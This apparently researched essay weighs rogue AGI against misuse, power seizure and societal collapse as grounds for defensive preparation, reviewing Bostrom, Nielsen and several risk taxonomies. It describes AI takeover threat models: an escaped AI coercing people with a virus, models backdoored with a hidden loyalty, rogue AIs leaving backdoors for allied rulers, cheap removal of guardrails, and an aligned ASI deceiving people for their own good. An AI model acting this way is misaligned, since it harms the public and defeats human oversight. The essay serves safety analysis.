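# Rogue AGI and other threats as grounds for defensive preparation against advanced AI

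## Defensive preparation and the threats it may answer

Defensive preparation against advanced AI means reducing the harm AI can do without trying to change which AI capabilities exist or who has them. Examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, fixing flaws in widely used software, keeping backup power in hospitals, and equipping courts and legislatures to check a government that has powerful AI.

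People often justify defensive preparation against advanced AI by the danger of a rogue AGI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that does most cognitive work at least as well as people. A rogue AGI is one that acts on goals no person gave it and that people can no longer correct or stop. Some writers, including the scientist Michael Nielsen, think the case for preparation stands even if no AI ever goes rogue, because people may use obedient systems to kill many people or take over a state, or because society may break down without anyone intending it. The disagreement affects which defenses to fund, since a vaccine stockpile could help against a virus but not against a coup, where a strong constitutional court might help.

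### Adapting to AI and changing AI

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the management of AI risk into two kinds of intervention. "Capability-modifying" interventions change which AI systems exist or who can use them. For example, a company might train its model to refuse dangerous requests, or release it only to approved customers. "Adaptation" changes the rest of society so that a given AI capability does less damage even if it spreads just as widely. Defensive preparation is adaptation in this sense. The distinction between the two kinds of intervention comes from climate policy, where mitigation means emitting less carbon dioxide and adaptation means preparing for the warming that happens anyway.

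Their everyday example is road traffic, where speed limits and safety campaigns helped bring down pedestrian deaths. The example can be extended to distinguish preparation from alignment and limits on development, the two approaches most easily confused with it. Alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend, corresponds to steering that responds correctly to the driver. A limit on development corresponds to a regulator refusing to license a car that is too fast for any public road. Preparation corresponds to a bollard in front of a crowded pavement, which stops a car whether its steering has failed or its driver has aimed it at the crowd. Better steering prevents the mechanical failure, but it doesn't stop a driver who intends to hit people and may even help that driver hit more of them.

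Bernardi and colleagues give several reasons for not relying on limits and safeguards alone, none of which depends on a rogue AGI. Training costs fall, so more developers can build a model of a given ability. The computing for GPT-3, an early large language model, cost at least $4.6 million in 2020 by one estimate, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. A rule that once applied to a handful of firms would in time have to cover small companies and perhaps private citizens. Some developers release models without safeguards, and small teams that hold a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) can often remove the safeguards cheaply. Limits also block good uses, since a model that has unlearned virology is less help to a medical student.

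The same paper traces harm through five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and that harm leads to wider damage. Capability-modifying interventions act on the first two steps, and adaptation acts on the other three. Suppose a criminal uses a language model to write spear-phishing messages, which are fraudulent emails tailored to one recipient. The target company can hide its staff's contact details to make the dangerous use harder or more costly (avoidance). To keep the use from succeeding (defence), it can train staff to spot the messages and let very few people open the most sensitive files. To limit the damage if the use does succeed (remedy), it can keep false documents among the real ones so that the thief gets less of value.

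Some measures are harder to classify than the definition suggests. As a "defence" against a slow loss of control to AI decision-makers, Bernardi and colleagues list heavy investment in making AI systems act as people wish. This is alignment in the ordinary sense, and it changes the systems themselves. They also recommend staged release, in which a company widens access step by step, because the delay gives society time to adapt, but this changes who has the capability. A planner who counts such measures as preparation will overstate how much protection remains if alignment fails or a model leaks. It seems safer to keep to the definition and classify both measures elsewhere.

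The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines resilience roughly as a society's capacity to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. The report reviews evidence for governments and drew on advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. Against cyberattacks, it lists multi-factor authentication as a way to resist, splitting networks into segments as a way to absorb, and offline backups as a way to recover. Bernardi and colleagues use the word more narrowly, to mean the ability to repeatedly identify risks, choose responses, carry them out and measure whether they worked. A city that had good backups but did not habitually look ahead would be resilient in the report's sense but hardly in theirs.

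How much defensive preparation can help depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning the resources needed to carry out an attack compared with those needed to prevent or absorb it. The balance differs between pathogens and software, and AI may shift it in either direction.

### Four threats, and how others divide the field

The threats that society may need to prepare against include rogue AGI, misuse, seizure of power and societal collapse. In misuse, people deliberately use AI to cause mass harm, for example by biological or cyber attack. In a seizure of power, a person or small group uses AI to take control of at least a state without legitimate consent. Societal collapse is the lasting loss of the institutions and infrastructure that a large population depends on.

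An accident is harm from an AI system that no person intended. The term covers far more than rogue AGI, since a system with no goal of its own may wreck a power grid through a plain fault. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, call such faults "pure malfunctions" and argue that they might still occur if researchers solved the alignment problem. Power concentration is the wider process, deliberate or not, by which a few people come to hold most power. It can happen through a coup, but also through a market in which three companies end up doing most of the world's work.

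"Loss of control" is an even looser term. Bengio and colleagues apply it to scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Their chapter covers the active form, in which a system undermines control, and sets aside the passive form, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they lose control. Stix and colleagues compared definitions across research, law and policy and found no agreement, even on whether the loss must be irreversible. They plotted twelve scenarios from the literature by severity and by persistence, the difficulty of interrupting the harm, and marked three bands: "deviation", which is easy to contain; "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage and is hard but possible to contain; and "strict" loss of control, such as human extinction. The axes use an arbitrary scale with economic impact as a proxy,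 so the bands are only aids to thought. They are still useful to defenders, because preparation has most to offer in the bounded band, where containment is possible but may fail without it.

Three overviews classify the risks of AI differently. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) names four sources of risk: malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. Bengio and colleagues use three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Barak, 2026), an informal essay by a computer scientist with posts at Harvard and OpenAI, lists five families of bad outcome and says that they overlap. The table shows where each overview puts the four threats.

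| Threat | Hendrycks and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues | Barak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AGI | Rogue AIs | Malfunctions, under loss of control | Misalignment and loss of control |
| Misuse | Malicious use | Malicious use | Catastrophic misuse |
| Seizure of power | Malicious use | No heading | Concentration of power; also geopolitical shift toward authoritarianism |
| Societal collapse | No heading | No heading; systemic risks come nearest | No heading; "hot mess", in which many smaller harms add up, comes nearest |

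The classifications disagree most about where to put the concentration of power. Hendrycks and colleagues treat it as "top-down" misuse, in contrast to "bottom-up" misuse by terrorists. Barak makes it a separate category. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey that sorts risks by who or what bears primary responsibility, puts it among systemic effects, beside mass unemployment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has no heading for it, although a foreword by India's minister for information technology names it among the subjects covered. The placement has practical consequences. The report gives examples of resilience measures for biological and chemical attacks, cyberattacks, and synthetic media and manipulation, and then for all risks together, so a planner who worked from those examples would find no measure specific to a government that turns AI on its opponents.

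Part of the trouble is that the overviews list different kinds of things. Some entries are causes, such as an AI race, which could lead to an escaped system or a war. Others are outcomes, such as authoritarian dominance, which could result from a race, a theft or an election. Hendrycks and colleagues sort by causes, which they call intentional, structural, accidental and internal to the AI, while Barak sorts mostly by outcomes, so neither list can simply replace the other.

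### Four questions for sorting a scenario

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reviews classifications that use other dimensions. Some separate decisive from accumulative catastrophes, some classify by who is accountable, and one asks whether the agency lies with people, an AI, both or neither. Together with the causal chain in Bernardi and colleagues, these suggest four questions to ask about any scenario.

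Threats differ in whose goal is being pursued, which may be a person's, an AI system's own, or nobody's. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses separate variables for the degree of autonomous misalignment and the severity of harmful human misuse, because a system can follow a murderous instruction exactly. If the goal is the system's own, no person gave it, and nobody can stop the system, the scenario is rogue AGI. If the goal is a person's, the scenario is misuse when that person wants to destroy and seizure of power when they want to rule. If no goal drives the harm, the scenario is a malfunction or a drift that may end in collapse.

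People can cause harm without intending it. A company that releases a system it knows to be unreliable is seeking profit and does not intend the deaths that follow. One of the accountability-based schemes classes such cases as "willful indifference". Intent matters because it determines whether threats of punishment can work. Bernardi and colleagues distinguish deterrence by denial, which makes an act harder, from deterrence by punishment, which attaches a penalty to it. Punishment deters only those who can foresee it and want to avoid it. That might include a terrorist and almost certainly includes a negligent company, but nobody knows whether it would include a rogue AGI.

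Threats differ in whether their harm is sudden or gradual. The omicron variant of COVID-19 infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of its detection and sequencing, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. Society took decades to act on smoking after the danger was well understood. Defences against a sudden harm must be in place before it arrives. A gradual harm leaves time to build them, but there may never be a day when anyone feels obliged to start. Each of the four threats has a fast and a slow version, so the pace of the harm needs to be recorded separately from the type of threat.

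A threat can be interrupted at three steps: avoidance acts on the use of the AI system, defence on the initial harm, and remedy on the wider damage that follows. All three are available against a cyberattack on a power grid. Human extinction has no remedy, so only avoidance and defence can help. The steps are harder to separate in accidents, where Bernardi and colleagues concede that what counts as the "initial harm" is partly a matter of choice. If a scenario can be addressed only through how developers build the system or to whom they release it, defensive preparation cannot help, and the scenario belongs to alignment or to limits on development.

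### Three cases that resist sorting

The first case is a rogue AGI that uses a pathogen. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a rogue AI could design and credibly demonstrate a lethal, contagious bioweapon, then threaten to release it if people acted against the AI. Barak retells a story from Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which an escaped AI called Sable creates a virus so that people desperate for a cure will give it computing power and physical resources. He finds this less realistic than a story in which a chain of increasingly capable systems escapes human control. The case counts as rogue AGI by cause, because the system is pursuing its own goal and no person intended the harm. The outbreak is sudden, but it can be interrupted at largely the same points as bioterrorism, through screening of DNA orders, early detection, protective equipment and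 rapid vaccines.

Defensive preparation only partly answers the threat of a rogue AGI, because threats of prosecution may not deter it and a vaccine that ends the outbreak leaves the AGI at large. In the Sable story, though, biodefence would both save lives and reduce the AI's leverage, which comes from the lack of a cure. A society able to produce a vaccine by itself would have less reason to hand over the computing power. This inference rests on one piece of fiction, and an AGI that could not use a virus might find another source of leverage.

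An AI system with a loyalty secretly planted by a person poses a different difficulty, because whether it counts as misaligned depends on whose intentions it is judged against. Suppose an engineer trains a widely used model to serve everyone normally until he gives a signal, and then to serve only him. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a precedent in software, where the programmer Ken Thompson gave himself a hidden way into computers running UNIX. The model looks misaligned to the company and its customers because it conceals a goal while passing its safety tests, but it is perfectly aligned with the engineer's intentions. Bengio and colleagues allow for both views, since they define a misaligned system as one that conflicts with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. They also discuss people who direct an AI to undermine control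 in the same chapter as systems that do so without being directed.

Because the goal is the engineer's and he intends the harm, this is seizure of power if he wants to rule and misuse if he wants to destroy. The pace is mixed, since the loyalty may lie dormant for years and then cause harm suddenly. Finding the loyalty in the model is the developer's job, not part of defensive preparation. But preparation can ensure that the army, the police and the payment system do not all run on the same model, so that one signal cannot subvert them all at once.

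A system that carries on with the engineer's orders after he dies is a borderline case. It is not a rogue AGI as defined above, because a person gave it the goal, yet no one can stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues face the same problem with people who deliberately release AI agents. A month after the release of GPT-4, an open-source project called ChaosGPT turned that model into an agent with instructions to "destroy humanity", though it got no further than reading about nuclear weapons and posting tweets. They classify such cases as malicious use, and the question about goals gives the same result. Once no one can withdraw the instruction, however, the defender's task is containment, as it would be for a rogue AGI.

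The hardest case to classify is a rogue AGI that works through a human ruler. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine rogue AIs that ally with factions or states, offer advanced weapons to governments that could not otherwise get them, and leave backdoors in whatever they build for their allies. The ruler intends to take power, while the AGI has a different goal that the ruler helps it reach. As long as the two agree, there may be no observable difference between this and an ordinary AI-assisted dictatorship. It helps to ask what would happen if they came into conflict. The case is seizure of power if the ruler could switch the system off and stay in office, and rogue AGI if the system could discard the ruler and carry on.

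That test clarifies the scenario for a planner, but it will rarely help as events unfold because nobody outside the ruler's inner circle can run it. Fortunately, the early defences are the same whether a human or an AGI is behind the scenario, since courts, legislatures and a press that can block an unlawful grab for power can block this one too. Later defences differ because removing the ruler ends a dictatorship but may not stop an AGI.

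### Counting each event once

The pathogen case belongs to rogue AGI by its cause and to biological catastrophe by its means. The palace case belongs to rogue AGI and to seizure of power. It follows that a planner cannot estimate the probability of each threat and add up the results. For any two events R and B,

P(R or B) = P(R) + P(B) − P(R and B).

In an invented example, the probability that a rogue AGI causes a catastrophe is 5 per cent, the probability that a pathogen made with AI causes one is 4 per cent, and scenarios that are both account for 2 per cent. The combined probability is 7 per cent rather than 9, because adding the first two figures counts the shared scenarios twice.

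Even if the two threats were statistically independent, adding their probabilities would overstate the total. The overlap would be 5 per cent of 4 per cent, or 0.2 per cent, a tenth of the figure just supposed, and the total would be 8.8 per cent. There is also good reason to doubt that they are independent, because the threats can cause one another. In one chain that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, competition leads a company to skimp on information security, its model leaks, and someone with malicious intent obtains it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls several catastrophic risks "independent" in the sense that they need separate remedies. Aligning every frontier system would by itself remove only the risk from misaligned AI, leaving the risks of misuse and of a gradual transfer of power to machines. Risks that need separate remedies can still be statistically correlated. The paper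 adds that each type of risk may arise at quite different stages, so a world whose first AGI behaves well could still face a misaligned successor. Estimates of these probabilities are therefore of little use unless they state the period they cover.

Some outcomes also exclude each other. A permanent human dictatorship and permanent rule by an AI cannot both be the final outcome, so anything that makes one more likely lowers the maximum possible probability of the other.

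*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates describing pathways from tallying their probabilities, which suggests a workable rule. A planner can list each scenario once, with a single probability and every label that fits. The planner then adds up all the scenarios to get the total risk, and adds up those a defence could interrupt, whatever their labels, to value that defence. With the invented figures, biodefence bears on 4 percentage points of risk. A planner who moved the overlapping scenarios into the rogue AGI column to avoid counting them twice, and then judged biodefence by the misuse column, would see only 2.

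### Whether human and AI takeover are one threat

*New 80k problem profile*, a post introducing an article by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours on extreme power concentration, reports that some people respond to this overlap by treating takeover by humans and takeover by AI as forms of power concentration, and see little meaning in the distinction. They argue that most takeovers would involve humans and AI systems seeking power together, and that the distinction would look blurred at the time. They add that even if it became clear who was in charge, it would hardly matter, because most of the value of the future would be lost either way.

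The complaint that the threats blur together is strong, as the ruler and his AGI show, and it favours defences that work without identifying which threat is present. The post suggests one such defence, transparency about who is using which AI capabilities and with how much computing power. The complaint about value is narrower than it seems. If it is right, the two outcomes should be rated equally severe, but they could still differ in how likely they are and in what would prevent them.

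Treating human and AI takeover as a single threat does damage in prevention, because a measure aimed at one can greatly change the risk from the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that misaligned AGI poses catastrophic risks, that aligned AGI creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by people, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of misuse. They think alignment methods could in principle avoid this side effect. If both risks were counted together as "takeover", a technique that lowered the risk from AI and raised the risk from its owners by the same amount would appear to have no effect.

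Barak describes a similar tension between control and distribution. Restricting the best models to governments and trusted companies may keep them from terrorists and make an escape less likely, but it also gives a few people capabilities that nobody else can match. *New 80k problem profile* mentions an argument that concentrated power is good because nothing else could stop an AI takeover. The post calls that argument "galaxy-brained", meaning overly clever, but a government could well find it persuasive. Anyone who wants to answer it has to estimate the risks of AI takeover and concentrated power separately.

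## Deciding whether preparation depends on a rogue AGI

Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute thinks defensive preparation should not wait, even for people who doubt that any AI will ever escape human control. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argued that the fundamental danger is the power AI confers, whether people or out-of-control machines wield it. He answered his critics in a postscript that June. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) restated the argument and said more about how societies pay for safety.

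Both essays concern artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI system that far outperforms people at nearly all cognitive work. Nielsen assumes that someone has built such a system and that it can also act in the physical world. His argument does not depend on when it is built.

### The argument, premise by premise

Nielsen starts from the claim that deep understanding of nature is "dual use", serving both good and harmful ends. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, but also to nuclear weapons, and he finds it hard to see how anyone could have had the benefits without the weapons. For biology, he offers the rule of thumb that a researcher who learns to control a process to make it safer can often use the same control to make it more dangerous. He admits that this is only a heuristic, and that whether deeper understanding does more good than harm is an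 empirical question. The premise seems sound for broad sciences but holds less well for narrow inventions such as a better air filter, which is one reason defenders can hope to make progress.

His next premise is that ASI would speed up discovery and let people with little skill use the results. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with real scientific training, and its leaders ran chemical and biological weapons programmes, hoping to bring about the apocalypse. They killed dozens of people, far fewer than they intended. Nielsen worries that ASI would give groups like this the competence they lacked. Experts can also miss a danger until it arrives. In 1954 the designers of the American Castle Bravo bomb expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that part of the fuel would stay inert. Many defences also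 need a coordinated response from a whole society, and institutions change more slowly than technology.

The premise about guardrails, the safeguards developers build into their systems, is the most contested. Nielsen doesn't expect guardrails on single systems to last, because armed forces, open-source groups and companies with legitimate research needs will want systems without them. He also argues that engineers have a clear target when building a system to "understand reality as deeply as possible", whereas a system with guardrails needs a line between safe and dangerous knowledge, which depends on a shifting social consensus. As evidence that guardrails can be removed cheaply, he cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, which spent a few hundred dollars on further training to make an open model far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents.

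That evidence concerns models whose weights anyone can download. A company that keeps its weights secret does not face the same problem until somebody steals them or builds an equally capable model. The premise therefore depends on how long the most capable guarded systems stay ahead of unguarded ones. Guardrails would achieve little if the lead lasted a few months, but a five-year lead would give society time to build defences, and the guardrails would have done a great deal of good even though they eventually failed.

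Nielsen concludes from these premises that the danger lies in the power ASI confers, and that a rogue ASI is a special case of that danger. His conclusion also requires that enough people be willing to use the power destructively and that defence fail to keep up, two assumptions he defends more briefly. He supports the first by pointing to apocalyptic cults and to the much more common desire to dominate others. He supports the second with a few historical examples, but these don't prove it in general, since he grants that existing institutions overcame the early problems of thousands of past innovations.

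### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nielsen's argument builds on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. As an example, Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery.

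Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, there is no reliable mechanism for solving global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

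He distinguishes four ways a world could be vulnerable. The last column of the table matches them to the kinds of threat that defensive preparation may have to meet.

| Bostrom's type | How devastation comes about | His illustration | Nearest kind of threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few people who want it will cause it | Nuclear weapons that anyone can make | Misuse by individuals and small groups |
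| Type 2a | Powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have incentives to do so | An arms race in which striking first is safe | Misuse by states |
| Type 2b | A great many people each do slight damage, and the damage adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Societal collapse |
| Type 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk, and bad luck does the rest | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Accident |

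A rogue AGI could arise in more than one of these ways. If developers know the risk but build the system anyway because they fear being overtaken, the case resembles type 2a, since Bostrom counts risks imposed on others among the harms that competition can encourage. If they misjudge the danger and would have built the system even with perfect coordination, the case is closer to type 0.

Nielsen's narrower version concerns a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and use, and that could end humanity or kill, say, more than 90 per cent of people. Bostrom's hypothesis requires only some devastating technology, which might be so expensive that only two superpowers could afford it. If people were bound to discover a recipe for ruin, Bostrom's hypothesis would be true, but it could also be true if no such recipe existed. Nielsen's claim is therefore stronger than Bostrom's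 and needs more evidence.

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) says he once thought that the existence of recipes for ruin depended only on physics and existing technology, but later changed his mind. Whether a microbe can cause a pandemic, for example, also depends on the immune systems it meets. By 2026 he preferred to ask how vulnerable the world is, rather than whether it is vulnerable. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous suffering but not extinction. By 1960 they could plausibly threaten humanity's survival, using a sizeable share of the world's resources, and he thinks bioengineering now makes it plausible that much smaller actors could cause world-changing destruction. The source of vulnerability matters for preparation because changes to buildings, hospitals and institutions can help if vulnerability depends partly on surroundings, whereas only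 limits on discovery could help if physics alone determined it.

Preparation is most useful, however, against dangers that are serious enough to need a costly response and tractable enough for the response to work. A greater danger does not always strengthen the case for it. Bostrom allows that some technologies may have no affordable defence, which would leave the world vulnerable for as long as anyone could make them. Money spent on protection against those technologies is wasted unless it reduces the number of attempts, and limits on development look better.

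Bostrom also gives a reason for not relying on a reduction in the number of would-be attackers. Nobody knows how many willing people a new weapon would need to devastate civilisation. Suppose the number could be anything from one to a million, with each power of ten equally likely. Halving the number of willing people moves it down by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 of a power of ten. Out of a range of six powers, that removes only

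0.3 / 6 = 0.05,

or 5 per cent of the possible cases. If the range covers three powers of ten, the figure is 10 per cent. These match the reductions that Bostrom calls plausible, and they favour measures that stop an attack or limit its damage whoever attempts it.

Bostrom proposes much stronger policing and much stronger global governance. He estimates that continuously monitoring everyone on Earth would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the price fell to about $140 per person a year, but he says he has not weighed the drawbacks. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) was sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too heavily on governance.

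### What fire safety costs

Nielsen argues that a cheap act can cause immense destruction, which many people feel is impossible. His example is fire, which one person can start for nothing and which can do billions of dollars of damage. He cites an estimate from the National Fire Protection Association, an American safety body, that fire cost the United States about 1.9 per cent of its GDP in 2014. Of that, $273 billion was spent on defence and $55 billion was losses. In his 2026 essay he puts American spending on fire safety at more than $300 billion, but that figure matches only the $328 billion total, which includes the losses.

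Americans thus spent about five dollars on defence for every dollar they lost. Much of the spending is hard to notice because it goes into the materials and layout of ordinary buildings. Nielsen argues that societies accept that people will have matches and, rather than trying to make the matches safe, change the surroundings through building codes, alarms and fire brigades. He compares an aligned AI system to a safe match, which is good in itself but does little to protect a city built of straw.

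The figures show that a rich society will spend money for generations on defence against a widespread danger that is easy to create, even though many people dislike the fire code. They don't show that five to one is the right ratio, because losses are low partly as a result of the defence, and nobody can observe how much would have burned without it. The totals also don't show whether the last billion dollars saved as much as the first.

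Fire is also easy to defend against in some respects. Most fires start by accident, stay local and do not adapt to sprinklers, whereas a pathogen can cross an ocean and a human attacker can look for the building without an alarm. Nielsen acknowledges that fire defences took millennia to evolve and hopes that nature holds no recipes a few orders of magnitude more damaging than fire. By simple scaling, a danger a hundred times as costly as fire, with defence and losses in the same proportion, would take 190 per cent of GDP, which no country could pay. Countries would have to develop cheaper defences first, or keep the danger out of reach.

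### Who pays for safety

Nielsen's advice on where to put effort depends on a distinction between market-supplied and non-market safety. Companies provide market-supplied safety because customers want it and failures hurt sales. His model is aviation, where deaths per airline passenger have fallen by a factor of roughly 50 in 50 years and a crash costs the manufacturer dearly. Non-market safety is everything that companies have too little reason to provide. Markets provide too little safety when harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos and cigarettes, or when it falls on people outside the sale, as with air pollution and fire. Nielsen expects many harms from ASI to have both features, since they may stay hidden in the models for years and no single company will clearly have caused them.

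Nielsen thinks the market supplies most alignment work. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It made chatbots more polite and helped make ChatGPT one of the most rapidly adopted consumer products in history. Nielsen argues that this success drew money and talent into a race towards ASI, so work that reduced one risk also brought forward the dangerous capabilities. He says many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have probably made extinction or something similarly bad more likely, and adds that he desperately hopes he is wrong.

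His practical rule is that the next person or dollar should go to work that AI companies neglect, since they will pay for market-supplied safety anyway. He suggests asking whether a piece of work makes AI companies more central and powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society, especially in governance and defence. He mentions several programmes that take this approach, including d/acc, Vitalik Buterin's proposal to favour defensive and decentralising technologies.

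The rule is useful, but it does not quite support Nielsen's division of the field. By his own test, markets neglect harms that are delayed and fall on outsiders. A system that behaves well for its customers for years and then turns on humanity would cause that kind of harm. Research on detecting such a system may therefore be as neglected as pandemic defence, even though it is called alignment. Nielsen's wording allows for this, because he says only that the market supplies most alignment work and that adding to it almost never makes sense.

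The market supplies some defence. A bank will buy protection against hackers without a charity's encouragement. A small hospital may not be able to afford it, and the volunteers who maintain a free software library have no customers to charge. A funder who used the rule to choose among defensive preparations would help the hospital and the volunteers rather than the bank.

The rule also covers more than preparation, because Nielsen counts a pause or slowdown in AI development as non-market safety, and both would change which capabilities exist. Someone persuaded by his whole argument could reasonably put all their resources into limiting AI development rather than into vaccines. He admits that he sees no complete path to success with either approach.

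### If one ASI comes to dominate

Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and a colleague of Nielsen's at Astera, raised an objection that Nielsen treats with respect. If the future leads to a "singleton", a single ASI that outcompetes every rival and determines what happens afterwards, then everything depends on that system's goals. The priority in that case is alignment, and a stock of protective masks would hardly matter.

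Nielsen replies that he never denied alignment could be a goal. He calls it a subsidiary goal, like arm strength for a swimmer who hopes to reach the Olympics, and says plenty of people will probably always be working on it. He adds that the focus on alignment has probably brought a singleton closer in time while making it less likely to happen, and says the issue is complicated.

This addresses where extra effort should go, but Byrnes was asking what decides the outcome. Byrnes seems right about that, and the disagreement is about how likely a singleton is. For example, preparation might lower the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points in a world with several competing ASIs and do nothing in a world with one. It would then be worth 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 points if the probability of a singleton is 30 per cent, and half a point if it is 90 per cent. Byrnes's objection therefore reduces the value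 of preparation in proportion to one's confidence in a singleton, and removes it only if one is certain. Even then, preparation might help people survive the years before one system took over.

A reader commenting on a repost of Nielsen's essay argued that what to do about ASI depends on whether people can control it, even if the danger may not. The reader wrote that people should coordinate ASI's development across companies and countries if they can control it, but may otherwise need to halt development or find ways to live alongside machines that direct themselves. That seems correct, and it limits how much Nielsen's argument can help a planner, because knowing that power is dangerous in anyone's hands is not enough to work out which defences would still work against an opponent more capable than any human.

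### A takeover without new weapons

Another reader in the same discussion argued that a rogue AI might not need a recipe for ruin. Companies could install AI in ordinary robots and give it control of more and more infrastructure. If all the systems then acted together, they could cut people off from food, water and power, and humanity could die out without anyone discovering a new technology.

Nielsen can reply that he counts ASI itself as a kind of recipe for ruin. But he concedes in the postscript that the first ASI will probably be extremely expensive to build, so it would not meet his definition of a recipe, and he can only add that cheaper ones would probably follow. The reader had foreseen this reply and thought it stretched the hypothesis. Bostrom's broader version covers the case more easily because it puts no limit on the technology's cost.

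Whether loss of control counts as a special case is partly a matter of definition, and it matters less than the practical point behind the objection. A planner who concluded from Nielsen that the danger lies in newly discovered weapons would pay for sensors, vaccines and screening. None of these would help against systems that already ran the water supply. The ability to run essential services without AI would help, together with limits on how much of those services any one system controls. Byrnes, who has written separately about the difficulty of defending the world against out-of-control AGIs, would probably doubt that even these measures were enough.

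### Whether this is misuse under another name

Many readers told Nielsen that he was just talking about misuse. He accepts that this is literally true in a sense, but says it misses his point, because how people deal with misuse strongly affects the risk of a rogue ASI, and vice versa. He also finds it plausible that an ASI will go rogue, and rejects readings to the contrary, but he objects to treating that danger as the whole case for catastrophic risk from AI. He says that people who can't believe in a machine takeover then dismiss all the other catastrophic risks too. He offers no survey to support this, though it fits the irritation that some prominent sceptics have expressed at takeover stories.

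The charge is fair to his leading example, in which a cultist asks an ASI to design a pandemic virus and help release it. That is misuse by any definition. But the charge would be unfair to the argument as a whole, because Bostrom's typology includes disasters that nobody wanted. Castle Bravo's designers did not mean to poison the people downwind, and a driver who adds a little carbon dioxide to the air does not mean to destroy anything.

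Even if the charge were entirely correct, it would barely weaken the case for preparation, because a planner has reason to prepare for misuse whether or not the argument for doing so is new. Some people are known to have wanted to cause mass harm, and the remaining questions are how much AI helps such people and how well defences work. Trials of AI help with biological work provide some evidence on the first question. The argument that rogue AGI is a threat is harder to check in advance, because it depends on how systems more capable than any yet built would behave.

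### Leaving defence to aligned AI

Nielsen says the "best skeptical response" is that humanity will cope as it always has. On this view, institutions will see smaller problems first and deal with them, and they will have ASI to help. He agrees that this will work well in the short term but doubts that it will in the medium term, because it assumes that capabilities grow slowly enough for institutions to adapt, and because an attack can be much simpler than the defence against it.

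In the discussion of Nielsen's essay, one reader argued that imperfect defences only buy time, whereas an aligned ASI could offer a stable solution that human institutions could not. Another thought that no plausible technology except biotechnology could become a recipe for ruin, and would leave the question to superintelligent AI. A third proposed aligning ASI to a principle such as refusing to develop technologies that human institutions can't keep up with.

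Such a refusal protects people only if every capable system also refuses, or if one system can stop the others. Nielsen's premise about guardrails makes universal refusal unlikely. A system powerful enough to stop all the others would be the singleton that Byrnes described, so hoping for a perfect guardian means relying on one dominant AI to have the right goals.

Even if an aligned ASI protected people, it might do so by deceiving them. In *Alignment is confinement*, a blog post replying to Nielsen, Interfluidity asks whom the ASI would be aligned with, given that people's values conflict, and then supposes for the sake of argument that they agree. An ASI devoted to their welfare might foresee that people would use some discovery to kill one another. It would then have reason to hide the discovery, and even to mislead people so that they didn't make it themselves. They would live safely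 as something like pets. The outcome of this thought experiment isn't inevitable, since designers might give heavy weight to people's right to make their own mistakes. But a planner who wants people to go on governing themselves can't count this kind of protection as a complete success.

It is much easier to accept the more modest hope that a merely very capable AI could find software flaws, design vaccines and spot outbreaks early. This help would be part of preparation and gives no reason to delay it, because other parts of the work are slower. An AI may design a better air filter in an afternoon, but somebody still has to manufacture it, pay for it and fit it in a hundred thousand schools. Nielsen raises, but has not resolved, the problem that work on independent defences will rely more and more on AI, and so will tend to strengthen the companies whose power it is supposed to balance.

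### Resilience without superintelligence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar recommendation from nearly the opposite premise. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI, like electricity or the internet, may have very large effects, but that these will arrive over decades as organisations learn to use it. They reject the idea that AI will become superhuman in the sense that matters for control, which they take to be power to change the world. They argue that people can keep that power for themselves by using tools, including AI, and by limiting what each system may do. They regard catastrophic misalignment as the most speculative of the risks they consider.

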